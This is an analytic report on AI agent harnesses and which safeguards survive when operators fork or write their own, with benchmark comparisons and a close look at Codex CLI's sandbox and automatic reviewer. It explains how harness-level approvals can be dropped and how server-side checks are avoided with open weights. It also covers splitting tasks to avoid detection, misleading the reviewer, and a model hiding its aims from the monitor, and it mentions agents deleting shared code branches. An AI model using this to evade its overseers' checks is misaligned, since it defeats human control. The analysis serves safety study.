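# Self-written and forked agent harnesses, and which AI safeguards survive them

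## The agent loop and the places where safeguards sit

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that turns the model's output into actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. The harness runs the model in a loop, offers it a set of tools, carries out the actions it requests and applies whatever checks the harness's developers wrote. Two widely used harnesses are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI. Many others have public source code, so a programmer can copy one and change it (the copy is a fork) or write a new one. A safeguard that exists only in the harness disappears when someone does this. Safeguards in other places may remain, so the location of a check matters as much as its quality.

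### What counts as a harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything in the agent except the model. It divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. The safety subsystem can be very small. In Mini-SWE-agent, a working agent in about 100 lines, it amounts to limits on cost and the number of steps.

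*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a loop, a tool interface, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. De Macedo calls a program without such a control a demo that relies on the model's word. That is reasonable advice to engineers, but it is awkward for a study of safeguards, because a harness would stop being a harness once someone removed its last such control. The wider definition is more useful here because it covers any program that runs the loop and carries out the actions, with or without checks.

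An agent harness is different from an evaluation harness, which runs a finished agent through test tasks and scores it. "Scaffold" is an older near-synonym for "agent harness". Some authors use it only for the instructions and tool definitions that exist before the model runs, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction on the grounds that harnesses keep rebuilding that material while they run.

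### One turn, step by step

A language model takes in text and returns text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. When a task needs an action, the model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In an example from the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, the harness's instructions describe a weather tool and how to request it. When a person asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model returns a line with the tool's name and the city. The harness extracts that line, looks up the weather and adds the result to the conversation, so the model can use it to answer.

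Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at full scale in OpenAI's Codex CLI. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the person's task, its own instructions, a list of available tools and facts such as the current folder.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, usually over the network to the vendor's servers.
3. The model returns either a final message or a tool call.
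4. The harness checks the tool call. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs the user's approval, and whether the file path lies inside the project.
5. If the call passes, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation.
6. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

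A single turn can repeat steps 3 to 6 hundreds of times. Step 4 is ordinary code that the harness's author chose to write, and the loop works without it.

The model also cannot independently observe step 4. Willison explains that models keep no memory between requests, so the harness replays the whole conversation each time. According to Anthropic, Claude never receives the code behind a user's tool, only the tool's description and the result it returns. Codex CLI does send the model a message describing the file and network limits and when to ask for permission, but the limits themselves are implemented elsewhere.

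The one exception is that Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and one kind of code execution, on its own machines and handles that part of the loop there. A harness author can leave those tools off and supply others, but can't control how Anthropic's versions run.

### The same request in two harnesses

If a person asks an agent to tidy up a project, the model might return a call to the shell tool (the tool that runs typed commands) with a command to delete a folder of old drafts. A harness with approval logic shows the person the command and runs it only if they approve. Given the same model output, a harness without approval logic runs the command immediately and deletes the folder.

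Claude Code alone can behave in all of these ways, depending on its mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode stops for consent before most shell commands. A mode meant for quick editing runs ordinary deletions inside the project folder without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place as a classifier (a model that reads a request or an action and flags or blocks it), and recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode by default. Another mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment where the program can do no damage. According to the same documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model. Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the program allows.

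The model produces the same output under two harnesses only if both send it the same input. A harness that leaves out the message about permissions sends a different prompt, and the model may respond differently. The conversations also diverge after the first tool call, because one harness returns a refusal and the other reports success. Despite these differences, the permission check is still outside the model.

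### Four places for a safeguard, and who controls each

The operator is the person or group that runs the harness and gives the agent its task. From the operator's point of view, a safeguard can sit in four places.

| Place | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Approval prompts, restrictions on tools, limits on steps | Whoever runs the harness, since that person can change its settings, edit its code or use another one |
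| The operator's computer or network | A sandbox, a container, a company firewall | Whoever administers the machine or network, either the operator or an employer |
| The model's weights | Refusal of harmful requests, a trained habit of stopping to check | The vendor, if the weights stay on its servers; anyone with a copy, if they do not |
| The vendor's servers | Classifiers, account monitoring, identity requirements, access tiers | The vendor |

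The first two are easy to confuse because products usually ship them together. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between when the agent must stop for approval and what it can touch at all. A sandbox controls what it can touch, using the operating system or a container to limit the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach. A permission rule in the harness checks the text of a command before it runs. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program it names. A University of Vermont guide notes that the agent in Claude Code can reach a file through the harness's built-in file tools or through a shell command, and that different layers govern the two routes, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Codex CLI has a similar gap. Bolin writes that its sandbox applies to its own shell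 tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Replacing a harness can sometimes remove a check that runs outside it. For example, an operating system may enforce a sandbox only if the harness requests it each time it starts a command. If the new harness doesn't make that request, its commands run without the sandbox. A container or firewall that an administrator set up separately stays in force whichever harness is used.

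Claude Code's auto mode is a harness-level safeguard, judged by who can remove it, even though Anthropic's server can review actions. Anthropic explains that in many sessions Claude Code can request a review from the server, and that it denies an action when no verdict comes back. Because Claude Code makes the request and does the blocking, a different harness could skip both. A fully server-side safeguard is one that the vendor applies to every request it receives, whichever program sent it.

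Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Safeguards in the weights are habits of response that the vendor trained in, and they stay with the model in any harness. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of assuming an answer, and to recognise malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, treats such training as distinct from harness controls and complementary to them. Training makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, whereas a model cannot use a missing tool or a closed network port. Trained behaviour also depends on the text the model receives, most of which the harness supplies.

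The harness controls most of the prompt, but not quite all of it when the model is hosted, meaning that people use it over the network while the vendor keeps the weights. When Codex CLI sends a request to OpenAI, Bolin reports, OpenAI's server writes the system message, the highest-ranking part of the prompt, and fixes the order of the opening parts. The program on the user's machine supplies the tools and the other instructions. The vendor therefore controls a small part of the prompt and can see the whole request, even if someone outside the company wrote the harness. Bolin also notes that users can point Codex CLI at any server that implements the same interface. If that server is the operator's own machine, running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain), the vendor receives no requests and its server-side safeguards do not apply.

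### Five kinds of adversary

In security engineering, an "adversary" is anyone a safeguard has to work against, whatever their motive. The adversaries below differ in what they can change, and some of them only want fewer interruptions.

- A user who only changes settings. This person writes no code and uses the options that the harness already offers. Safeguards can hold here if someone else controls the settings: an employer, for instance, can centrally forbid Claude Code's most permissive modes.
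- A programmer who forks or writes a harness. Every check in the original program is now optional. The skill involved is not rare. Willison puts a simple tool loop at a few dozen lines of code, and Barbaste and colleagues print a 90-line starting point for readers to copy. Forks are also a normal part of the trade: Alibaba's Qwen Code is a fork of Google's Gemini CLI, and a community project called Claw Code reimplemented Claude Code's design in two other programming languages.
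- Someone using a stolen or false account. The account is what ties a request to a person, so this adversary weakens any safeguard that relies on knowing who is asking. Classifiers that read the content of requests still apply.
- An organised group with its own tooling. It has programmers, money, several accounts and time to try again after a ban. It can also divide a task so that no single request shows the whole.
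- Someone running downloaded weights. The vendor's servers are out of the picture, and the trained behaviour is open to retraining. What this adversary may give up is quality, since the strongest models are often hosted ones. Raschka, writing when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were recent, guessed that the open-weight GLM-5 could match them in a comparable harness, and labelled the guess speculative.

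These are roles more than types of people, and one person can hold several. For example, someone using a stolen account may well write a harness too. The list is not strictly ordered by strength, because a hobbyist with downloaded weights faces fewer of a vendor's controls than a well-funded group that depends on a hosted model.

### Protecting the operator, and protecting everyone else

Safeguards on agents serve two purposes that product documentation seldom separates. One is to protect the operator from the agent, which may misread an instruction or be redirected by hidden text in a web page (prompt injection). Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes cases of agents deleting branches (lines of work) in shared code repositories. Approval prompts are meant to prevent such harm, but they offer less protection than they appear to, since users accept 93% of them by Anthropic's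 own figures.

The other purpose is to protect other people from the operator, who may want help with a break-in or a fraud. An approval prompt can't do this, because the operator is the one who answers it. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says that Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants, and that the user is responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. An operator who deletes the approval logic gives up a protection of their own, so it is misleading to call this a defeated safeguard.

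The same distinction limits a popular argument for governing agents through their harnesses. Liu calls the harness a practical point of intervention and urges regulators to recognise it as a distinct object of governance, with documented permissions and approval gates. The risks Liu lists, such as prompt injection, mishandled passwords and agents that carry on after their instructions have changed, fall mostly on the institution that deploys the agent, so it wants the controls to work and will maintain them. The recommendation is sound for such an institution, but it does not constrain an operator who does not want to be governed and can write a harness in an afternoon.

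Some cases fall between the two purposes. A prompt that stops a well-meaning operator's agent from damaging a stranger's system protects the stranger as well as the operator. In a company, the operator and the administrator are different people, so a locked setting or a firewall can restrain an employee who would prefer to switch it off, but only on machines and networks the company controls. When the operator owns the computer and chose the harness, safeguards set by someone else can sit only in the model's weights or on the vendor's servers.

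## Mini-SWE-agent: a working agent in about 100 lines

Mini-SWE-agent is an open-source coding agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, and its core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives a rough idea of how little code an operator needs to replace a vendor's harness. Independent testers have run dozens of models in it, so there is some evidence on how much capability an operator loses by replacing the vendor's harness.

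### The parts of the program

The same group built a larger harness, SWE-agent, in 2024, with special tools for viewing and editing files. According to mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's own description, models have since improved so much that a useful agent can do without most of this. A run of the small version goes as follows:

1. The program fills a single template with its instructions and the task, and this text opens a list of messages.
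2. It sends the whole list to the model through LiteLLM, a library that gives many vendors' models the same interface.
3. The model replies with a command for the shell, its only tool.
4. The program starts a fresh process and runs the command in it.
5. It appends the command's output to the list and goes back to step 2.
6. The run ends when the model finishes, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps or on cost.

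Suppose the task is to fix a function that returns the wrong month. The model might list the files, search for the function, print the file that contains it, rewrite one line and run the tests, using five passes through the loop. A larger harness would offer separate tools for searching, reading and editing, but mini-SWE-agent uses standard command-line programs for all three.

The first version of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, so it worked even with models that could not make formal tool calls. The second version uses tool calls, and the same group's SWE-bench benchmark project warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

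Step 4 runs each command in a fresh process, so only what is on disk carries over to the next command. If the model changes folder in one command, the next one starts in the original folder again. The developers accept this because it makes isolation very easy. Replacing one function call moves every command into a container, though the operator decides whether to do this.

The program only adds to the message list. This makes debugging easier, because the log is exactly the text that the model received. But the program never shortens or summarises anything, which becomes a problem on long tasks.

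The two limits in step 6 protect the operator's budget and don't depend on what a command does. A command that deletes a folder counts as one step, the same as one that lists its contents.

### What the count leaves out

The 100 lines cover the agent loop. The environment (the part that runs commands), the connection to the model and the script that starts a run take another 100 lines in total, according to the front page of mini-swe-agent's documentation, *The 100 line AI agent that's actually useful*. LiteLLM, the shell, the command-line programs and any container are separate software.

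The downloadable package is even bigger. Barbaste and colleagues put it in a size band of about 5,000 lines. It includes a tool for running benchmark tasks in batches and a log viewer, which aren't needed for a working agent.

The model is by far the largest part of the agent that the 100 lines leave out. A shell is useful only to a model that knows how to search, edit and test with it. In 2024, SWE-agent used special interfaces to help models do these things. Models have since largely learned to do them without that help, so the operator still depends on whoever supplies the weights.

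### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Each task gives the agent a project's code and a GitHub issue that reports a bug or requests a feature. The agent writes a patch, a set of code changes, which is then checked with the project's tests. SWE-bench's developers made the set with OpenAI in 2024, and human reviewers checked that each description was clear and each task solvable.

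Mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified at release in July 2025, and its developers later reported over 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model. The original SWE-agent solved 12.5% of an earlier and larger version of the benchmark in 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that seven people had spent six months building it. The two versions of the benchmark differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the trend is clear enough. Better models made it possible to get higher scores with a smaller harness.

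The newest results come from Vals AI, an independent tester. In its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2%, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, solved 95.4%. GPT-5 had solved 69.0% in the same harness, and the weakest model on the list 7.8%.

Vals AI also measured Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, about two points above the developers' figure, though both used the same model and nominally the same harness.

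### Why the benchmark lost its standing

By the time of the 97% score, SWE-bench Verified was no longer a credible measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

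These findings make the newest scores look odd. The audit implies at least 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so if Vals AI used the original tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Familiarity with the published fixes very likely helped, though a faulty test doesn't reject every correct solution, and a strong model may often guess what the test's author had in mind. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores are already close to the maximum.

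The benchmark's flaws matter less for comparing two harnesses than for comparing two models, because a model run in both harnesses has memorized the same fixes. But a model that has memorized a fix needs very little from its harness, so the benchmark probably understates how much a good harness helps.

The tasks are also short, so they offer little chance to measure a harness's value. By Vals AI's breakdown, 455 of the 500 take up to an hour, and only three take more than four hours.

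### DeepSWE and the claim to beat the vendors' harnesses

DeepSWE is a newer benchmark from Datacurve, a company that sells training data for AI models. Programmers wrote its 113 tasks, which span 91 projects, from scratch so that no published answers exist. Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, says in the talk *DeepSWE* that the average reference solution is 668 lines long, about five times the figure for SWE-bench Pro, an earlier, similar benchmark.

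DeepSWE's harder tasks separate models far better than those in SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI found GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within four points of one another in mini-SWE-agent. On the DeepSWE leaderboard at its launch in May 2026, the same three models scored 70%, 54% and 10% in the same harness. The limits on how long each model could reason may have differed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 74.1% on a revised version of DeepSWE, according to *DeepSWE 1.1*, LLM Reference's collection of published scores.

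Every current entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard ran in mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores. The leaderboard therefore compares only models, and can't show that mini-SWE-agent beats Claude Code or Codex CLI.

Datacurve ran a separate comparison with the vendors' own harnesses on ten tasks from SWE-bench Pro and reported similar performance. With only ten tasks, solving one more would raise a harness's score by ten points. The write-up of Shi's talk acknowledges that the pilot does not show that harnesses are interchangeable.

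LLM Reference reports that Alibaba's Qwen team ran Qwen3.8-Flash on DeepSWE in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and that it scored highest in mini-SWE-agent, at 58.7%. The result comes from the model's own developers and gives no margin. Still, it is one case of the simple loop doing better on long tasks, with a model that has no special tie to Claude Code.

### What a million lines of code are for

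A working agent can be written in about 100 lines, so the size of the commercial harnesses needs some explanation. Barbaste and colleagues estimated the size of all eleven systems in their study. These estimates are rough, and lines in different programming languages are not equivalent, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Approximate size in lines | Harnesses | Number of tools |
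|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Mini-SWE-agent | 1 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | Aider, Mistral Vibe | Mistral Vibe 12 or more; Aider relies on 13 formats for editing files |
| 80,000 to 110,000 | OpenHands, Pi | 25 or more; 7 |
| 500,000 or more | Claude Code, OpenCode, OpenClaw | 43; 17; at least 109 |
| 600,000 or more | Gemini CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI | 35 or more; 69; 25 to 30 |

Codex CLI is the largest, at about 1.1 million lines. The Claude Code entry describes a copy of its source code that became public in March 2026, so the current program may differ.

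Most of the additional code has little to do with completing a task. About three-fifths of OpenCode's source, excluding tests, is for the programs people use to access it: a terminal display, a website, a desktop application and a kit for other developers. According to the study, Codex CLI has more than 100,000 lines each for things like plugins and the connections between its parts. It also has a voice feature. Other code recovers from errors, keeps costs down, stores knowledge between sessions and lets several agents work together.

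Some of it is safety code, and Codex CLI has a lot of it. But a harness's size doesn't reliably indicate how much safety code it has. The study lists no sandbox for OpenCode or OpenClaw, which each have at least half a million lines, while mini-SWE-agent can run its commands in a container.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated loop does not predict a better benchmark score, but their evidence for this is weaker than their source-code work. They quote SWE-bench Verified scores from spring 2026 of 77.6% for OpenHands, over 74% for mini-SWE-agent, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex CLI. Each project reported its own score with a model of its own choosing, so Barbaste and colleagues removed the numbers from their main table. The scores do show that a very simple loop can score in the same range as the large systems.

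### How much skill and time it takes

The 90-line harness that Barbaste and colleagues print implements ten of their eighteen design recommendations, so it is slightly more than a toy example. The study also found that the developers of all eleven systems wrote their agent loops by hand instead of using a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications. A newcomer therefore doesn't have to master a specialised library before writing an agent.

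Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, who develop mini-SWE-agent, teach readers to build an agent in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*. They start with one of about 60 lines that uses no outside packages except one to reach the model. They call the job "super simple" and say that mini-SWE-agent is built the same way. But they have built agents for years, and a reader may find it harder.

Two other accounts come from outside the group. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, a tutorial on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, instead uses a ready-made library and adds tools that other people have written. Herzog, in *Learning in public*, describes building a first coding agent with the help of someone else's tutorial. Herzog had found products such as Claude Code "somewhat mysterious", but afterwards saw them as language models with carefully designed connections to a programmer's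 tools.

According to all the accounts, a person needs to know how to write basic Python, call a model over the network and start a program from code. Working programmers learn these skills early, but they are a real obstacle for someone who has never programmed.

The time needed to build an agent is harder to estimate. Tutorial writers often promise a result in an hour or an afternoon, but these claims about their own lessons leave out readers who gave up, and people mostly publish first attempts that worked. An afternoon is a reasonable guess for a competent programmer who wants a basic loop. A dependable agent for long tasks would take much longer to build from scratch, but hardly anyone has to do that because so many harnesses are open source.

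Someone who can't program can still get a harness by installing mini-SWE-agent or another open one unmodified. The line count therefore matters more for changing a harness than for getting one. A person can read a 100-line program in full and quickly find where to add or remove a check, which would take much longer in a program of a million lines.

### The evidence that the harness hardly matters

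The most careful comparison is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR is a research organisation whose main measure of AI agents, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, and critics had suggested that the vendors' more elaborate products would give higher results.

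One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is about as simple as mini-SWE-agent. The agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, is more complicated. Before every action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. The harness then carries out the one rated highest. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex CLI.

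Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to even. Codex CLI beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the vendor's product did worse.

To check whether the vendors' harnesses had run out of tokens (the units of text that models read and write), METR gave Claude Code four times its original allowance, and the result barely changed. Some of the failures came from the scoring code, and METR corrected those.

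The logs also showed a few behaviors that suit a product better than a test. GPT-5 in Codex CLI ended many runs by offering to do more work, though there was no user to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its written plan even after it had turned out badly.

This is good evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than the headline. Only the Opus comparison tests a simple loop against a commercial product. In the GPT-5 comparison, the commercial product had the simpler loop, and METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, METR's own harness, than in ReAct. If that holds up, a more elaborate harness did help GPT-5. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026. METR also expects that people mostly use the vendors' harnesses interactively, whereas its tests had no person in the loop.

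Vals AI's table offers a more recent check, with two models that ran both in mini-SWE-agent and in their vendor's harness.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

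The simple loop scored higher with both models, by 14 tasks out of 500 for Opus 4.8 and 31 for GPT-5.5. The Opus 4.8 gap is not much larger than the disagreement between two testers over Gemini 3 Pro. The mini-SWE-agent runs also cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long, which suggests that the models reasoned for longer. The safer reading is that the vendors' harnesses gave no advantage in accuracy on these tasks and may well be cheaper and faster, not that simplicity raised the scores.

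*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached a similar result with other harnesses. Only the largest score difference between any two harnesses had a margin of error that excluded zero. The harnesses failed in different ways, and each failed in the same way with both models in the study. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while the OpenHands agent kit tended to use up its turns. According to the paper, the choice of harness affects cost, delay and how much a developer has to supervise, even where it hardly affects the score.

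### The evidence that it matters a great deal

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a different kind of task, the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text the model receives at each step.

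That is a difference of 37 points for one model, far larger than any in the coding comparisons. A plausible cause is how the harness manages the record of past steps, which keeps growing during a long interactive task. A model can process only so much text at once, so the harness has to select what to keep, shorten or drop. If it does this badly, a capable model can get a mediocre score.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, since other vendors' models can also run in the standard harness. The higher figure is the relevant one for estimating what an operator could get out of the model. But it comes from one model on one benchmark, using features from the model's own vendor, and context management written by someone else might not work as well.

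Raschka thinks the harness can be the reason one model works better than another. He notes that extra training for a particular harness usually helps, and that OpenAI for a time maintained separate GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex models. METR similarly worried about its own test that the Codex version of GPT-5 might suit Codex CLI better, but doubted that this would even double the time horizon.

Research on automatic harness design also suggests that a bare loop leaves out parts that improve performance. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering, a system by Lin and colleagues that starts from an agent with only a shell, much like mini-SWE-agent. It then changes the agent's tools, memory and other parts based on records of the agent's performance. The final version reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with models from other families. When Lin and colleagues tested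 the components separately, the gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools). The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) contributed nothing by itself.

Newer models easily beat 71.9% in an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. A better model may bring the same improvement as the evolved harness did, which would explain why the coding comparisons of 2026 find so little benefit from the harness. For safeguards, it matters more that software improved the harness, because an operator who starts with a shell and a loop may not need the skill to improve them.

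The finding about prompts may not be general either, because bad instructions can apparently do harm even if good ones add little. Shi describes a sentence in SWE-bench Pro's standard instructions that told agents the tests were already taken care of. In the runs Datacurve examined, this sentence discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from testing their own work.

### Where a minimal loop gives up capability

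A minimal loop is almost as accurate as a more elaborate harness on programming tasks that would take a person about an hour and can be checked by running tests. METR found the same for longer autonomous tasks, at least with Claude Opus 4.5. With a minimal loop, the operator may pay more and wait longer.

Mini-SWE-agent keeps the full record of a task and has no way to shorten it, so a run fails when the record outgrows the model's context. This already affects benchmark scores, because DeepSWE counts such runs as failures, as Epoch AI notes. Models with larger contexts can sustain longer runs, and the leading ones do well on DeepSWE, so the simple loop can evidently handle tasks of that length. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that managing context carefully can also help well before a run fails.

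Mini-SWE-agent is also weak at work that spans many sessions, because it starts each task with an empty message list. Codex CLI agents, by contrast, keep a memory between sessions.

A minimal loop also handles one line of work at a time. Barbaste and colleagues cite an internal test at Anthropic in which a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2% better on research tasks than a single agent. Such a system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Even so, a single loop would probably do worse on tasks that involve searching many sources at once.

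None of these benchmarks measures break-ins or fraud, and people who study AI-driven hacking have built special harnesses for it, such as ARTEMIS. Still, the general pattern probably applies to these attacks too. An adversary with a short job that a shell can handle loses very little by leaving the vendor's harness. One running a long campaign needs context management, memory and coordination between agents, and would have to write that code or take it from a larger open harness. Codex CLI, whose source code OpenAI publishes, already includes all three.

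## Codex CLI: what its approvals and sandbox protect, and who can remove them

Barbaste and colleagues use Codex CLI as their example of the most extensive safety system in their study, at the opposite end of the range from mini-SWE-agent. Because its source code is public and its checks run on the user's own computer, it is a good test of whether elaborate checks can restrain a person who doesn't want them.

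### One command through four layers

Suppose a person asks Codex to fix a failing test. The model works out that a software library is missing and returns a tool call with a shell command to download and install it. Barbaste and colleagues found four layers of checks in the July 2026 source code that can affect this command.

Codex compares the beginning of the command with the patterns in policy rules written by the user or an administrator. A rule can allow a matching command, forbid it or send it for approval. It can also include sample commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule. In this example, no rule covers the installer.

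Hooks are separate programs that Codex runs at set moments. A hook that runs just before a tool call can block it. Codex copied the names of its hook events almost word for word from Claude Code. A company might use a hook to record every command, or to stop any that touches its live systems. In this example, the hook records the command and lets it continue.

The installation needs the network, which the default sandbox blocks, so the model sends a request to run the command outside the sandbox. This request normally goes to the user, or to a second model if the user has turned on automatic review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not the first model's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything. If the reviewer takes too long or returns an unreadable answer, the command does not run.

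If the reviewer approves, the installation runs outside the sandbox. If it refuses, Codex tells the model not to try to get the same result another way, and to find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

The sandbox matters more for the next command, which runs the tests. That command needs no network and changes only project files, so Codex runs it inside the sandbox without asking anyone. The operating system then enforces the limits:

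- On Linux, a tool called Bubblewrap gives the command a restricted view of the computer, in which it can write only to chosen folders and has no network. A second mechanism, seccomp, limits what the command can request from the core of the operating system.
- On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with the system.
- On Windows, Codex starts the command with reduced access rights. If the user runs Codex in Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, it uses the Linux sandbox.

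These limits also apply to any program the command starts. Even inside a writable folder, Codex keeps its own settings and the project's version-control records read-only, so a command in the sandbox can't loosen the limits on later commands.

### Sandbox mode and approval policy

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox mode, which controls what a command can touch, and the approval policy, which controls when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes several combinations of the two.

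| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Ask when needed | Codex reads files and answers questions, and needs consent to edit, run commands or use the network |
| Project folder writable | Ask when needed | Codex edits and runs ordinary commands in the project, and needs consent to write elsewhere or use the network |
| Project folder writable | Never ask | Codex has the same limits but no way to request an exception |
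| No sandbox | Never ask | Codex can do whatever the user's account can do, which OpenAI calls full access |

Turning off the prompts therefore doesn't turn off the sandbox. The third combination is stricter than the second in one respect, because nobody can grant an exception by mistake.

Codex recommends the second combination for a folder under version control, where earlier versions of the files are usually recoverable, and read-only mode for other folders. Commands have no network access by default. Web search is a separate tool. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to hidden instructions. In full access, the default changes to fetching live pages.

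By default, Codex CLI protects files better from being changed than from being read. Barbaste and colleagues describe a Linux sandbox that makes the whole file system readable and only chosen folders writable. A command can read a private document outside the project unless the user or an administrator has excluded it. Blocking network access is the main thing that stops the command from sending the document elsewhere, so a request for network access deserves more attention than it may seem to.

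### OpenAI's evidence on the automatic reviewer

OpenAI released the reviewer in April 2026 and published its own measurements a week later. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that constant prompts had led some users to switch to full access and others to approve commands without understanding them. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority had also allowed every command that begins with the name of one popular programming language. Such a rule allows almost anything, since a short program can do most of what a shell can.

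Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for relying on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Codex fits this description only partly, because in OpenAI's snapshot the sandbox let about 93% of actions run without review by a person or a second model.

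OpenAI also tested the reviewer's decisions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Reviewer approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic cases of an over-eager agent, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | Reviewer refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data | Reviewer refused 99.3% |
| The same test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Reviewer refused 90.2% |
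| The hard cases of a benchmark called MonitoringBench | Reviewer refused at least one action in 96.1% |

The 99.1% figure shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but not that its approvals were correct, because the comparison is with users who may have approved out of habit. The safety figures come largely from synthetic cases, since OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones, and the post doesn't give the number of cases. The reviewer let through about one in ten over-eager actions. OpenAI says the extra misses in the wider prompt-injection test were mostly cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to stop, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

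OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company says the reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee of security. It also doesn't expect the reviewer to stop a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

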